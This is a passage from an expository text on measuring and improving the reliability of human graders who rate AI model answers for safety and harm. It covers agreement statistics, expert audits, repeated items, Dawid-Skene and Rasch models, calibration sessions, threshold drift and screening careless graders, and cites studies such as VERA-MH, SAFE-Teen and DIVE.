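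Measuring agreement between each pair of graders can show which grader disagrees with the others. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced people labelled whether texts expressed stigma, and their agreement (Gwet's AC) was 0.62. In the next round, a newcomer joined two of them and agreement fell to 0.22. The newcomer's agreement with the other two was only 0.08 and 0.11.

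Much of this was a difference in threshold. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, and the others in 30.0% and 24.7%. Rates this far apart meant that the newcomer had to disagree with each of them on at least 36.7% of items, even if all three ranked the items in the same order. But the figures don't show who was right, because a newcomer who noticed stigma that both others missed would stand out in the same way.

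### Auditing by an expert

In an expert audit, someone more qualified regrades a sample of the work. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had a more experienced team rate 210 randomly chosen items, and the ordinary graders matched that team's ratings 91% of the time on average. An audit like this assesses the graders as a group, since the items are spread across all of them.

Judging one grader takes many more items than judging graders as a group. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), 17 pairs of students ranked three models' answers by how harmful they were. Each pair settled on a joint ranking, so there is no way to calculate how often the two students differed. Two experts then regraded five prompts from each pair, 85 in all. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the students' rankings scored 0.66 against the experts' and 0.67 against those of a language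 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five prompts are too few to judge any one pair, because a pair that matches the experts 80% of the time has a 33% chance of matching them on all five.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how large an audit has to be. In their model, a grader chooses the better of two answers. The grader attends to a share η (the Greek letter eta) of the items and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that the grader agrees with an expert is

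(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how clear-cut the items are. For a single pair of answers, c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that an attentive grader prefers the first answer and q is the chance that the expert does. If everyone prefers the same answer, c is 1. If opinion is evenly divided, c is 0, and even the most attentive grader matches the expert only half the time. A c of 0.3 describes pairs on which attentive graders and experts both split about 77 to 23.

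When c is 0.3, a grader who reads everything (η = 1) agrees with the expert 65% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items (η = 0.8) agrees 62% of the time. The expert would have to regrade about 2,800 items to tell these two graders apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a best case, in which the auditor knows how opinion divides on every item and makes perfect use of that knowledge. On three of the four datasets they examined, including Ji and colleagues' safety data, even this ideal auditor needs roughly 100 to 500 items per grader. The auditor needs far fewer on the fourth, which consists mostly of clear-cut pairs. These figures are rough because the researchers estimated the division of opinion from existing scores and reward models rather than asking many people about each pair.

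The cost of a weekly expert audit is hard to justify. If each grader produces 1,000 grades a week, experts have to regrade a few hundred of them per grader. Liu and colleagues point out that a company able to afford this could pay the experts to do the grading instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

### Asking the same grader twice

Their alternative is to show each grader some items twice, as translation researchers do, and see whether the grades match. Attentive people sometimes change their minds, so the model includes a quantity δ (delta) for honest inconsistency. It is the share of attended items on which the grader is so undecided that the grade is no better than a coin toss. The chance that a grader's two grades match is

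½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

The table compares the two methods. The last column gives the number of items needed to keep both kinds of error at 5%.

| Method | Reads everything (η = 1) | Guesses at a fifth (η = 0.8) | Gap in points | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit, ambiguous items (c = 0.3) | 65% | 62% | 3 | 2,800 |
| Expert audit, clear-cut items (c = 0.9) | 95% | 86% | 9 | 110 |
| Repeated items, steady graders (δ = 0.1) | 95% | 86% | 9 | 110 |
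| Repeated items, wavering graders (δ = 0.64) | 68% | 64.4% | 3.6 | 1,900 |

On ambiguous items, having graders grade the same item twice is a far better check than comparing their grades with an expert's, if the graders are consistent, because a grader can disagree with the expert and still give the same grade both times. The two methods work equally well on clear-cut items.

The formula assumes that a grader who skips an item skips it both times. If graders instead skip at random each time, the second grader's self-agreement drops from 86% to 79%, and repeated items reveal the guessing even sooner.

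The case for repeated items depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues say it should be, but they tested the method only on simulated graders. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small test in which ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 pairs (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called one answer much better, but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better.

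If those ten people read everything carefully, δ was about 0.64 (the last row of the table), and repeats lose most of their advantage. The true figure is probably lower. People could answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a mismatch. A forced choice would have prevented those mismatches. These were also personal preferences, and a good safety rubric should make people more consistent. Even so, a δ of 0.1 looks optimistic for close calls.

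The same 68% would result if people had read only 40% of the pairs and had a δ of 0.1. Repeated items measure only the product η(1 − δ), so they can't distinguish a careless grader from an undecided one. An organiser has to first estimate δ by giving repeats of the same kind of item to people known to be careful.

How consistently people rate the same item twice varies a great deal from task to task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people rated how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale, but that is a loose standard, since two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. Still, the correlation between different people's ratings of similarity in meaning was only 0.445, so this may be a task where people disagree with each other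 more than with their own earlier ratings. Repeat ratings are most useful for such tasks.

In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels, then repeated the task weeks or months later. The labels from the two rounds matched with a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had invented the seven labels.

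Ratings of language model answers can also be inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, someone gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

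### How a bad grader can pass

A grader who presses "safe" every time without reading will always match their own earlier grades. In a batch where 2% of answers are harmful, a careful grader who catches 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones will do so only about 96% of the time. The formulas hide this problem because they treat inattentive graders as answering at random. An organiser should choose many of the repeated items from answers that someone has flagged, and use them alongside hidden reference items, half of which are harmful.

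The same weakness complicates another of Ghafouri and colleagues' results. When they removed the less consistent people from the harmful-prompt data, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases grades towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Removing graders for inconsistency alone could therefore favour those who use one end of the scale.

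A grader can also apply the wrong rule consistently. Chloe, who knows no chemistry, will pass the bleach answer today and again next month. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise point out that a person who reads "helpful" in a rubric as "informative" may be highly consistent while measuring something the organiser never asked about. Asking graders to explain a few of their grades is a better way to find such misreadings than checking for consistency.

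Graders look more consistent than they are when they remember their earlier grades. Suppose they recognise half of the repeated items and copy their first grade. With a δ of 0.1, self-agreement rises from 95% to 97.5% for the careful grader and from 86% to 93% for the grader who guesses at a fifth of the items, so the gap between them halves. Reversing the order of two answers reduces this effect a little, and so does a longer delay. Shvets left at least five weeks between sessions, but an organiser who waits that long will have collected five weeks of bad grades before noticing the problem. The policy may also have changed by then, so a grader who applies it correctly should grade some items differently.

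Repeats take up working time, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* notes that retesting can encourage carelessness and lower standards in tired people. If every repeat comes at the end of a shift, the organiser will measure fatigue. Scattering the repeats through the day avoids this.

### Estimating the grades and the graders together

When several people grade the same answers, an organiser can estimate how accurate each of them is without an expert or any repeats. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979, for cases where several doctors record the same facts about a patient and nobody knows which record is right. Applied to safety grades, it works like this:

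1. Treat the majority grade for each answer as correct for now.
2. Calculate each grader's hit rate and false-alarm rate against those grades.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is harmful, giving more weight to the graders who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose Finn, Grace and Hugo all grade the same 1,000 answers, half of which are harmful. Finn and Grace agree on 82% of them, and Hugo agrees with each of the others on 58%. If their mistakes are independent, and each grader is as likely to miss a harmful answer as to flag an acceptable one, we can work out each grader's accuracy from these three percentages. Two graders with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Accuracies of 90% for Finn and Grace and 60% for Hugo fit the percentages,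 because (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82 and (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.58.

Accuracies of 10%, 10% and 40% fit the graders' answers as well as 90%, 90% and 60% do, if the presumed correct grade for every item is reversed. The method therefore has to assume that most graders do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's steps reach the same answer gradually, and they also work when harm is rare or when a grader makes one kind of mistake more than the other. Finn and Grace each start with a hit rate of 91%, measured against the majority grades, and Hugo starts with 67%. Hugo's figure is too high because Hugo's vote always decides the majority on the 180 answers where Finn and Grace disagree. Hugo's rate falls to 61% on the next round, and the estimates settle at 90%, 90% and 60%. A majority vote would accept Hugo's verdict on those 180 answers, but the method gives it only a 60% chance of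 being right, so the organiser knows which answers to send to an expert.

When harmful answers are rare, the estimates are unreliable. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are harmful, each grader's hit rate is estimated from those 20, and nobody knows for certain which ones they are.

The method fails badly when most graders share a mistake. Suppose five people grade 1,000 answers, and 100 of these recommend dangerous mixtures of household chemicals. Four graders know no chemistry and pass all 100, while the fifth, a chemist, flags them. All five correctly grade the other 900 answers, half of which are harmful. The method will classify the 100 mixtures as acceptable and estimate that the four make no errors and that the chemist has a false-alarm rate of 100 in 550, or 18%. Adding more graders who know no chemistry raises the method's confidence in the wrong answer.

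The method makes this error because it assumes that graders' mistakes are independent. Four people who each miss harmful answers at random would almost never miss the same 100, so the method calculates that the chemist is far more likely to be wrong. The clustered disagreements in Zhao and colleagues' study suggest that real graders share mistakes too.

A few hidden reference items on household chemicals would reveal the problem, because the four graders would fail every one. Entering the correct grades for 20 of the mixtures would not correct the other 80. The method gives each grader a single hit rate for all subjects, so it would still favor the four graders' answers over the chemist's. Someone who knows chemistry would have to regrade the rest.

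## Do calibration tasks make graders apply the same standard?

A grader might flag only the answers that seem very bad to him. To bring his standard closer to the other graders', an organiser can use a calibration task, which is practice grading with feedback or discussion. Published results vary widely. Some clinicians agreed well after calibration, while three psychiatrists agreed less than would be expected by chance on one of their scales. Calibration seems to work best when the organiser turns each disagreement into a written rule, though graders' thresholds can still shift once the real grading begins.

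### From anchored examples to a qualifying test

A full calibration has six steps:

1. The organiser gives the graders a rubric with anchors, each with its agreed grade and the reason for it. The most useful anchors sit next to a boundary, such as the mildest answer that still counts as harmful.
2. Everyone grades the same practice items alone.
3. The organiser compares the grades item by item. A grader who is more lenient than the others on nearly every item probably has a different threshold. If the whole group splits on one kind of item, the rubric is probably unclear.
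4. The graders explain their reasons for the disputed grades. The organiser decides each case and adds the decision to the rubric.
5. Each grader takes a qualifying test alone, on new items with known grades.
6. During the real work, the organiser keeps checking whether anyone's standard has drifted.

Step 4 matters most. Suppose a user wants to lose weight before a wedding, and the model suggests going three days without food but adds that anyone with a health condition should see a doctor first. Ben passes the answer because of the warning, and everyone else flags it. If the organiser only tells Ben that the answer is harmful, he learns how to grade that answer, but a rubric rule that advice to go without food for more than a day is harmful even with a warning also lets him grade similar answers he has never seen.

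*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter version, used for recordings of customer service calls. Three people new to the product each scored the same five calls on eight qualities. They then met with a moderator, discussed their disagreements one quality at a time and agreed on how to read the rubric. The group left the rubric's anchors unchanged and kept only informal notes.

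The three then scored 209 recordings from 1 to 5. For audio clarity, one person's average was 3.66 and another's was 4.78 for the same recordings. For speech clarity, the averages differed by up to 1.11 points. Large differences in severity remained after five practice calls and some informal notes, but without scores from uncalibrated people, there is no way to tell whether the meeting had narrowed them.

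A qualifying test can reveal such differences if it includes borderline items like the tree stump answer, which grader B flags 77% of the time and grader C 26%. With ten such items, B will flag six or more about 94% of the time, and C about 2% of the time.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes on calibration. They reviewed every scale, discussed the anchors, graded practice answers and talked through their differences. Each then graded 360 answers to invented messages about mental health alone, without knowing which of four language models had written each answer. They rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight scales, for qualities such as empathy, correctness and the severity of any potential harm.

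The three psychiatrists agreed poorly, with intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging their ratings raised the range only to between 0.22 and 0.56. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly an answer explains the model's limits and when to seek professional help. Krippendorff's alpha for that scale was −0.20, which means the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have by chance.

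The graders also disagreed most where mistakes could do the most damage. A typical rating was 0.60 points away from the average of the three for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference between the suicide and ADHD answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points.

On the boundaries scale, Psychiatrist C rated 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a 2, while Psychiatrist A spread ratings over 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A rated 4. In interviews afterwards, C explained giving high grades only to answers that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

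The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies, and they doubt that more calibration would help. Prolonged discussion might only make the group conform, and settling a dispute assumes that there is a correct answer. One of the psychiatrists said that no objective test exists for a good response.

An unclear rubric may be a simpler explanation for part of the disagreement. Level 2 on the boundaries scale, "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", combines two separate faults. Level 4 combines a clear statement of the model's role with a recommendation to seek care where needed. An answer that suggests seeing a therapist but never mentions being an AI meets half of each description. C seems to have graded the missing disclaimer and A the referral. They may also disagree about what a chatbot owes its users, as Eva would, but they had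 Dev's problem of an unclear rubric too. Both could have correctly reported whether an answer contained a disclaimer, and the organiser could have decided how that affected the grade.

C gave the highest average ratings on both harm scales, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. The researchers take this to mean that C saw the most danger, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. But on the printed rubric, a 5 means that no harm is foreseeable. Either C thought the answers were almost harmless, which would weaken the case for a single strict philosophy behind all of C's ratings, or C used the scale backwards despite 90 minutes of calibration.

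Agreement was also low partly because average scores close to 5 leave little room for scores to differ between answers. That can't explain the disagreement on the boundaries scale, where A's average was 1.69 points higher than C's.

### Six clinicians and a 30-question form

Clinicians grading similar material agreed far more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), which tested VERA-MH, an automated benchmark of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians from Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark, graded 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, with three clinicians grading each one. Their alpha was 0.77.

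The clinicians answered 30 questions about particular behaviours rather than rating general qualities from 1 to 5. One question, for example, was whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. The answers produced a grade of best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant on each of five dimensions. The worst behaviour on a dimension determined its grade.

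This form settled in advance the question that psychiatrists A and C disagreed about. A chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI gets "suboptimal" for boundaries, whatever the clinician thinks of such reminders.

When one behaviour can decide a grade, a single different answer on the form can move the grade from one end of the scale to the other. Bentley and colleagues compared the clinicians' grades in pairs and found that 229 of the 1,350 pairs (17%) didn't match. In 63 of those, one clinician had chosen "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

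The two studies differ in many ways.

| | *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | 3 psychiatrists with different specialities | 6 psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company |
| Items | 360 single answers | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Grading form | 8 ratings from 1 to 5 | 30 questions on specific behaviours |
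| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Grades given | Mostly in the upper half of the scale | 31% best practice, 34% suboptimal, 24% high potential for harm, 12% not relevant |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 over all scales | 0.77 |

Because this comparison isn't controlled, any of these differences could explain part of the gap. Bentley and colleagues warn that their figure may be inflated because their graders worked at one company and shared its training and rules on risk. They also don't know whether agreement would hold up without intensive training and regular feedback. The grades in their study were spread fairly evenly, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. Isolating the effect of the form would require giving one group of clinicians the same answers and having half the clinicians use each form.

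A study of computer security comes closer to this, because the same experts applied two different scales to one set of items. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) had three experts label pieces of text that attackers put into web requests. The severity scale had five levels, each defined by concrete consequences, from harmless probing to running any command on the server. The experts' weighted kappa for severity, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.71 to 0.80 on the first attempt. It was 0.22 to 0.41 for scores of how well an explanation captured the attack's purpose. Naming the consequences probably helped, though severity may also have been easier to judge because the items ranged from ordinary requests to attacks that take over a server.

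### What two calibration sessions left unresolved

Specific criteria don't remove every disagreement. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) evaluates how chatbots treat teenagers who talk about their mental health. Clinicians helped refine its 22 criteria over 11 rounds. Ten clinicians then graded 30 simulated conversations in two calibration rounds, 10 in the first and 20 in the second. Three of them graded each conversation independently, deciding whether each criterion applied and whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it.

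The three clinicians had an alpha of 0.55 and gave three different answers in 46 of 658 cases (7%). This happened in only one of 450 cases in Bentley and colleagues' study, which also used four categories.

Mock and colleagues say the sessions helped make the criteria more workable, but two difficulties remained. Clinicians struggled to tell a partial failure from a complete one. An organiser can reduce that problem by listing what each partial grade requires, or by dropping the middle category. The clinicians also could not agree on how far a chatbot should go in asking about risk. If a teenager mentions feeling low, a question about suicide might uncover a danger or introduce a worry that wasn't there. An organiser who needs one standard will have to decide how far the chatbot should go.

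Mock and colleagues attributed the remaining disagreement to differences in values, priorities and assumptions among clinicians from varied specialities and workplaces. They reported a single alpha for both rounds, so it can't show whether the second session increased agreement among the clinicians.

OpenAI faced the same difficulty in its October 2025 work on sensitive conversations, for which it consulted more than 170 mental health experts. Its clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time, but these rates include agreement by chance, so they can't be compared directly with Bentley and colleagues' 0.77. The corresponding kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if half the answers were acceptable, and only 0.09 to 0.28 if 80% were.

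Disagreement on this scale does not by itself cast doubt on the improvement OpenAI found. Suppose that clinicians make independent mistakes and are equally likely to misjudge acceptable and undesired answers. Agreement of 74% then means that each is right about 85% of the time. If the true share of undesired answers fell from 40% to 20%, they would report a fall from about 43% to 29%. Random mistakes would therefore make the improvement look smaller than it was. If the clinicians judged one model more strictly than the other, the improvement could look larger or smaller than it was.

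### Agreement after discussion

Some projects report how well graders agree after they have discussed the items. Suppose two graders independently agree on 70 of 100 answers. They discuss the other 30, and one of them changes their grade each time, so they now agree on all 100. If they settled each case without agreeing on a general rule, they will independently agree on only about 70 of the next 100.

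Sun and colleagues avoid this mistake. The table shows their three experts' agreement on the explanation scores at each stage.

| Stage | Weighted kappa between pairs of experts |
|---|---|
| First independent scores | 0.22–0.41 |
| Rescoring with firmer anchors | 0.53–0.65 |
| After feedback on the consensus and discussion | 0.93–0.97 |

Sun and colleagues say the last row describes only convergence and is not independent evidence of reliability. The experts had seen the others' positions and worked towards a common score. The middle row is more informative about the anchors, although the experts were rescoring items they had already seen.

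A fourth expert checked all 200 attacks to provide independent evidence. This expert's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.854 with the agreed scores, and 92.5% were within half a point of them. This is good evidence if the expert could not see the agreed scores while working, since seeing them would have biased the expert towards them.

A group's grades may be wrong even if a newcomer gives the same grades without seeing them. In a meeting, graders may defer to the most confident or senior person, and that person's error can become a rule that newcomers learn. Graders can limit this by recording their grades and reasons before the discussion. The organiser can then see whether the final grade followed the better argument or just the senior person's first opinion.

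After a calibration session, the organiser should measure agreement on new items that nobody has discussed. Graders may agree on the old items only because they settled those grades in the session, so that agreement doesn't show that they would apply the same standard to other items.

### Correcting for severity with arithmetic

If some graders are still harsher than others after calibration, an organiser can try to remove the difference from the data. The simplest way is to standardise each grader's scores, as translation researchers do.

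Standardising each grader's grades assumes that every grader saw a similar mix of answers. Suppose one grader handles a model that gives harmful answers 20% of the time and another handles a model that does so 2% of the time. Standardising gives both sets of grades the same average, so the difference between the models disappears. Randomly assigning answers from both models to both graders would prevent this.

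A grader whose ratings rarely vary causes a different problem. Psychiatrist C's ratings for boundaries averaged 2.13, and 92% of them were 2s, so their standard deviation was only about 0.5 to 0.7. A rare 4 from C would become a standard score of roughly +3 or +4, while a 4 from psychiatrist A, whose average was 3.82, would stay close to zero. In a combined score, C's few unusual ratings would outweigh most of A's.

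A better method estimates the answers and the graders together. Testing organisations use one called the many-facet Rasch model. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, it compares the probability P that a grader gives a grade k with the probability of the grade just below:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = h − g − t(k)

Here h is how harmful the answer is, g is how reluctant the grader is to give high harm grades, and t(k) is how hard it is for an answer to reach grade k, whoever the grader is. Suppose an answer has an h of 1.5 and the threshold for grade 3, t(3), is 0.5. Ben is reluctant, with a g of 1, so the right-hand side is 0 and he is equally likely to choose 2 or 3. A stricter colleague has a g of −1, so the right-hand side is 2 and the colleague is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to choose 3 as 2.

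A computer finds the values of h, g and t that best fit all the grades, and the organiser reports h as the severity of each answer. Unlike standardising, the model can allow for one grader having received worse answers than another. It needs the graders to be linked, either by answers they have both graded or through a chain of other graders. Without that link, a harsh grader with mild answers looks the same as a lenient grader with harmful ones.

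The model also does not allow for graders whose severity varies between scales, as psychiatrist C's did. C's ratings averaged 0.55 points lower than A's across all eight scales. Adding 0.55 to all of C's ratings would raise C's average for boundaries only to 2.68, still more than a point below A's. It would also raise C's average for severity of harm from 4.73 to 5.28, above the scale's maximum of 5. An organiser could estimate C's severity separately for each scale, but this takes more data and still cannot explain why C is different.

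Sometimes the difference is the most valuable thing in the data. Like Dawid and Skene's method, this model would discount the lone chemist's flags, because it measures severity relative to the other graders. To reduce the problem, the organiser can fix h for hidden reference items at the agreed value, and the model will then measure each grader against the answer key instead of against colleagues. (Whether to keep a dissenting grade that reflects a sincere difference in values is a separate decision.)

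### When harmful answers become rare

A grader who passes the qualifying test can still drift. Bentley and colleagues checked for this drift by calculating alpha after each block of 30 conversations. It was 0.81 after the first block, 0.78 after two and 0.77 after all three.

Each of these figures includes the earlier blocks, so the actual fall is slightly larger. Alpha for the second and third blocks alone must have been around 0.75. Each block also used a different chatbot, and some chatbots' answers were harder to grade, so the clinicians' standards may not have changed. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that agreement might have fallen further without the feedback between blocks.

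Agreement between graders is a poor check for drift, because they may all drift in the same direction. This can happen when a model improves and bad answers become rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range, but for some participants that share was later cut to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did this even when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they were told to be consistent and paid for it.

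The effect also occurred with faces. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the experiment closest to safety grading, participants acted as members of an ethics committee and judged whether written proposals for scientific studies were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became less common, participants started to reject more of the ambiguous ones.

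A similar shift could hide a large improvement in a model. Suppose a team has a discrimination of 1.9, like graders B and C, and its threshold starts at 0.95, midway between the two bell curves. The model then improves, and its harmful answers fall from 100 in 1,000 to 10. The last column shows how often the team flags borderline reference items placed at 0.8 on the scale of evidence.

| | Threshold | Answers flagged of 1,000 | Borderline reference items flagged |
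|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 100 harmful answers | 0.95 | 237 | 44% |
| New model, 10 harmful answers, no shift | 0.95 | 178 | 44% |
| New model, 10 harmful answers, lower threshold | 0.65 | 264 | 56% |

The new model gives a tenth as many harmful answers, but the team flags more answers than before. The size of the shift in this example is invented, since nobody has measured it in safety graders. Graders also might not always shift this way. Le and colleagues' search workers seem to have made the opposite mistake, expecting the common answer and missing the exceptions. This may be because those workers had seen explanations of their errors, while Levari's participants received no feedback.

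Graders' thresholds could move in either direction, so the organiser needs a measurement that does not depend on how many harmful answers the model gives. The organiser can get this from reference items. If every batch contains the same proportion of them, with the same mix of harmful, acceptable and borderline items, the share of reference items that graders flag should stay level. A rise from 44 to 56% in the share of borderline items flagged would show that the threshold had moved, even if the graders still agreed with each other.

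Borderline items reveal the shift best, but detecting it takes many grades. If ten graders each judge 20 borderline items a month, the difference between two months has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 12-point rise would probably stand out. For one grader judging 20 items a month, the standard error is about 16 points, and the same rise could easily be chance. The organiser can therefore monitor the team monthly but has to pool several months to judge one person.

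The items also have to be new to the graders. A grader who remembers passing an item in March may pass it again in June, even if they would now flag a similar new item.

Reference items may not stop the drift. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 answers a grader saw were reference items, and half of those were harmful, but only 59 answers in the whole batch were harmful. That is about 6%, the level at which Levari's participants had already changed their idea of blue. Without the reference items, only about 1% of the answers would have been harmful. An organiser who cuts back on checks once graders are experienced may therefore cause a shift and lose the means of noticing it.

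An organiser comparing two models can avoid much of the problem by shuffling their answers into the same batches. A grader whose threshold falls halfway through the month will then flag more answers from both models. If the older model's answers were graded last year, the organiser can mix a sample of them, unlabelled, with the newer model's and have the current graders judge both.

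## How can a careless grader be told from a sincere dissenter?

Suppose a team judges 100 answers and the majority flags 10 of them. Ana presses "safe" every time without reading, so she agrees with the majority on 90 answers. Iris reads everything and flags the same 10, plus 15 more in which a user said something racist and the model changed the subject, because she thinks the model should have objected. Iris agrees with the majority on 85 answers, so an organiser who drops the graders with the lowest agreement will drop Iris before Ana.

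Correcting for chance helps in this example, since Cohen's kappa with the majority is 0.5 for Iris and 0 for Ana. It helps less with real graders. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three filters on data whose organisers had already identified the poor graders, who were 19 of the 123 people in DICES and 40 of the 207 Mechanical Turk workers in a survey. The first filter used each person's average kappa with the others. The second, CrowdTruth, also scores agreement but makes allowances for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a descendant of Dawid and Skene's method and estimates how often each person ignores the item and gives a habitual answer.

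Removing nobody from DICES treats all 123 people as good graders, which is correct for 104 of them. The kappa filter and MACE did slightly better, especially when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody as it removed more people. In the survey, no filter beat removing nobody. Removing more people also moved the average grades away from those of the good graders, so Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5%.

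Most of the known poor graders graded much like everyone else. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, rather than clicking at random as many filters assume. This finding partly reflects how poor graders were identified, because the DICES team had removed people for giving every conversation the same label. But a simulation by Fleisig and colleagues is consistent with it. When they added artificial graders who always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and the kappa filter did no better than removing nobody.

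### Applying a policy or recording opinions

Whether Iris's 15 extra flags are mistakes depends on what the grades are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. In prescriptive grading, everyone applies one written standard, whatever they think of it. In descriptive grading, the organiser wants to learn how different people see harm. Ana's passes are useless for either aim. If the policy allows a model to change the subject, Iris's flags are errors in prescriptive grading but useful data in descriptive grading.

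The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

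People given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did, and they disagreed about much the same posts, so they seem to have relied on their own views. A safety organiser who supplies a one-line definition of harm will probably get opinions too, but will record them as decisions about policy, so nobody can say whether Iris made a mistake.

Röttger and colleagues point out that low agreement in a descriptive project may reflect real differences of belief, so agreement can't measure the quality of the work. The organiser needs other evidence that the graders were reading the answers.

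### How DIVE screened 707 people

The DIVE project, reported in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), shows how an organiser can collect that evidence. Its aim was descriptive. It recruited people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 images made from prompts. Each person saw about 50 images with their prompts, and rated how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it. Comments were mostly optional. A person can take in an image at a glance, so some of the time limits below would not suit written answers.

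The screening had four steps:

1. Each person also rated five attention checks, all harmless. One was a photo of an Irish dog, with a prompt asking for exactly that. The expected rating was "not at all harmful".
2. The researchers marked 20 people as low quality because they had rated fewer than 45 items or answered fewer than four of the checks.
3. Software flagged people for any mistake on the checks, a total time under 20 minutes, fewer than two comments, many inconsistent answers, or more than 35 choices of "not harmful".
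4. Reviewers read each flagged person's work and decided whether to keep it.

The count of "not harmful" choices could catch people like Ana, who would pass all five harmless checks, but it could also catch careful people. Professional raters trained in safety policy had called only 24% of these images unsafe, so someone who always agreed with them would choose "not harmful" for about 38 images in 50. The 20-minute limit was also weak evidence of carelessness, because it was less than one standard deviation (21 minutes) below the average time of 37 minutes.

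The reviewers therefore had to look at why someone had been flagged. They could excuse a mistake on a check if the person had chosen "unsure" or explained the rating. They looked for mechanical patterns across the two harm questions, nonsensical reasons for harm, and ratings made in under 10 to 15 seconds with occasional long pauses between them. They could keep a person's data if the comments were substantive. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the project, quotes a woman who objected that an image showed Argentinians living a stereotypically poor life. Her comment makes it clear that she had looked at the image, even if a reviewer might disagree with her.

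According to Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025), the project removed 70 of the 707 people, or 10%. If the 20 from the second step are among them, the reviewers discarded 50. The 10% is twice the limit that Fleisig and colleagues recommend, but that limit applies to filters that use only the grades, and DIVE also used times, checks and comments. The reviewers could still have made mistakes, for example by calling a reason nonsensical because they didn't recognise the stereotype. Google has published and labelled the removed people's 3,246 ratings, so other researchers can test whether leaving them out changes the results.

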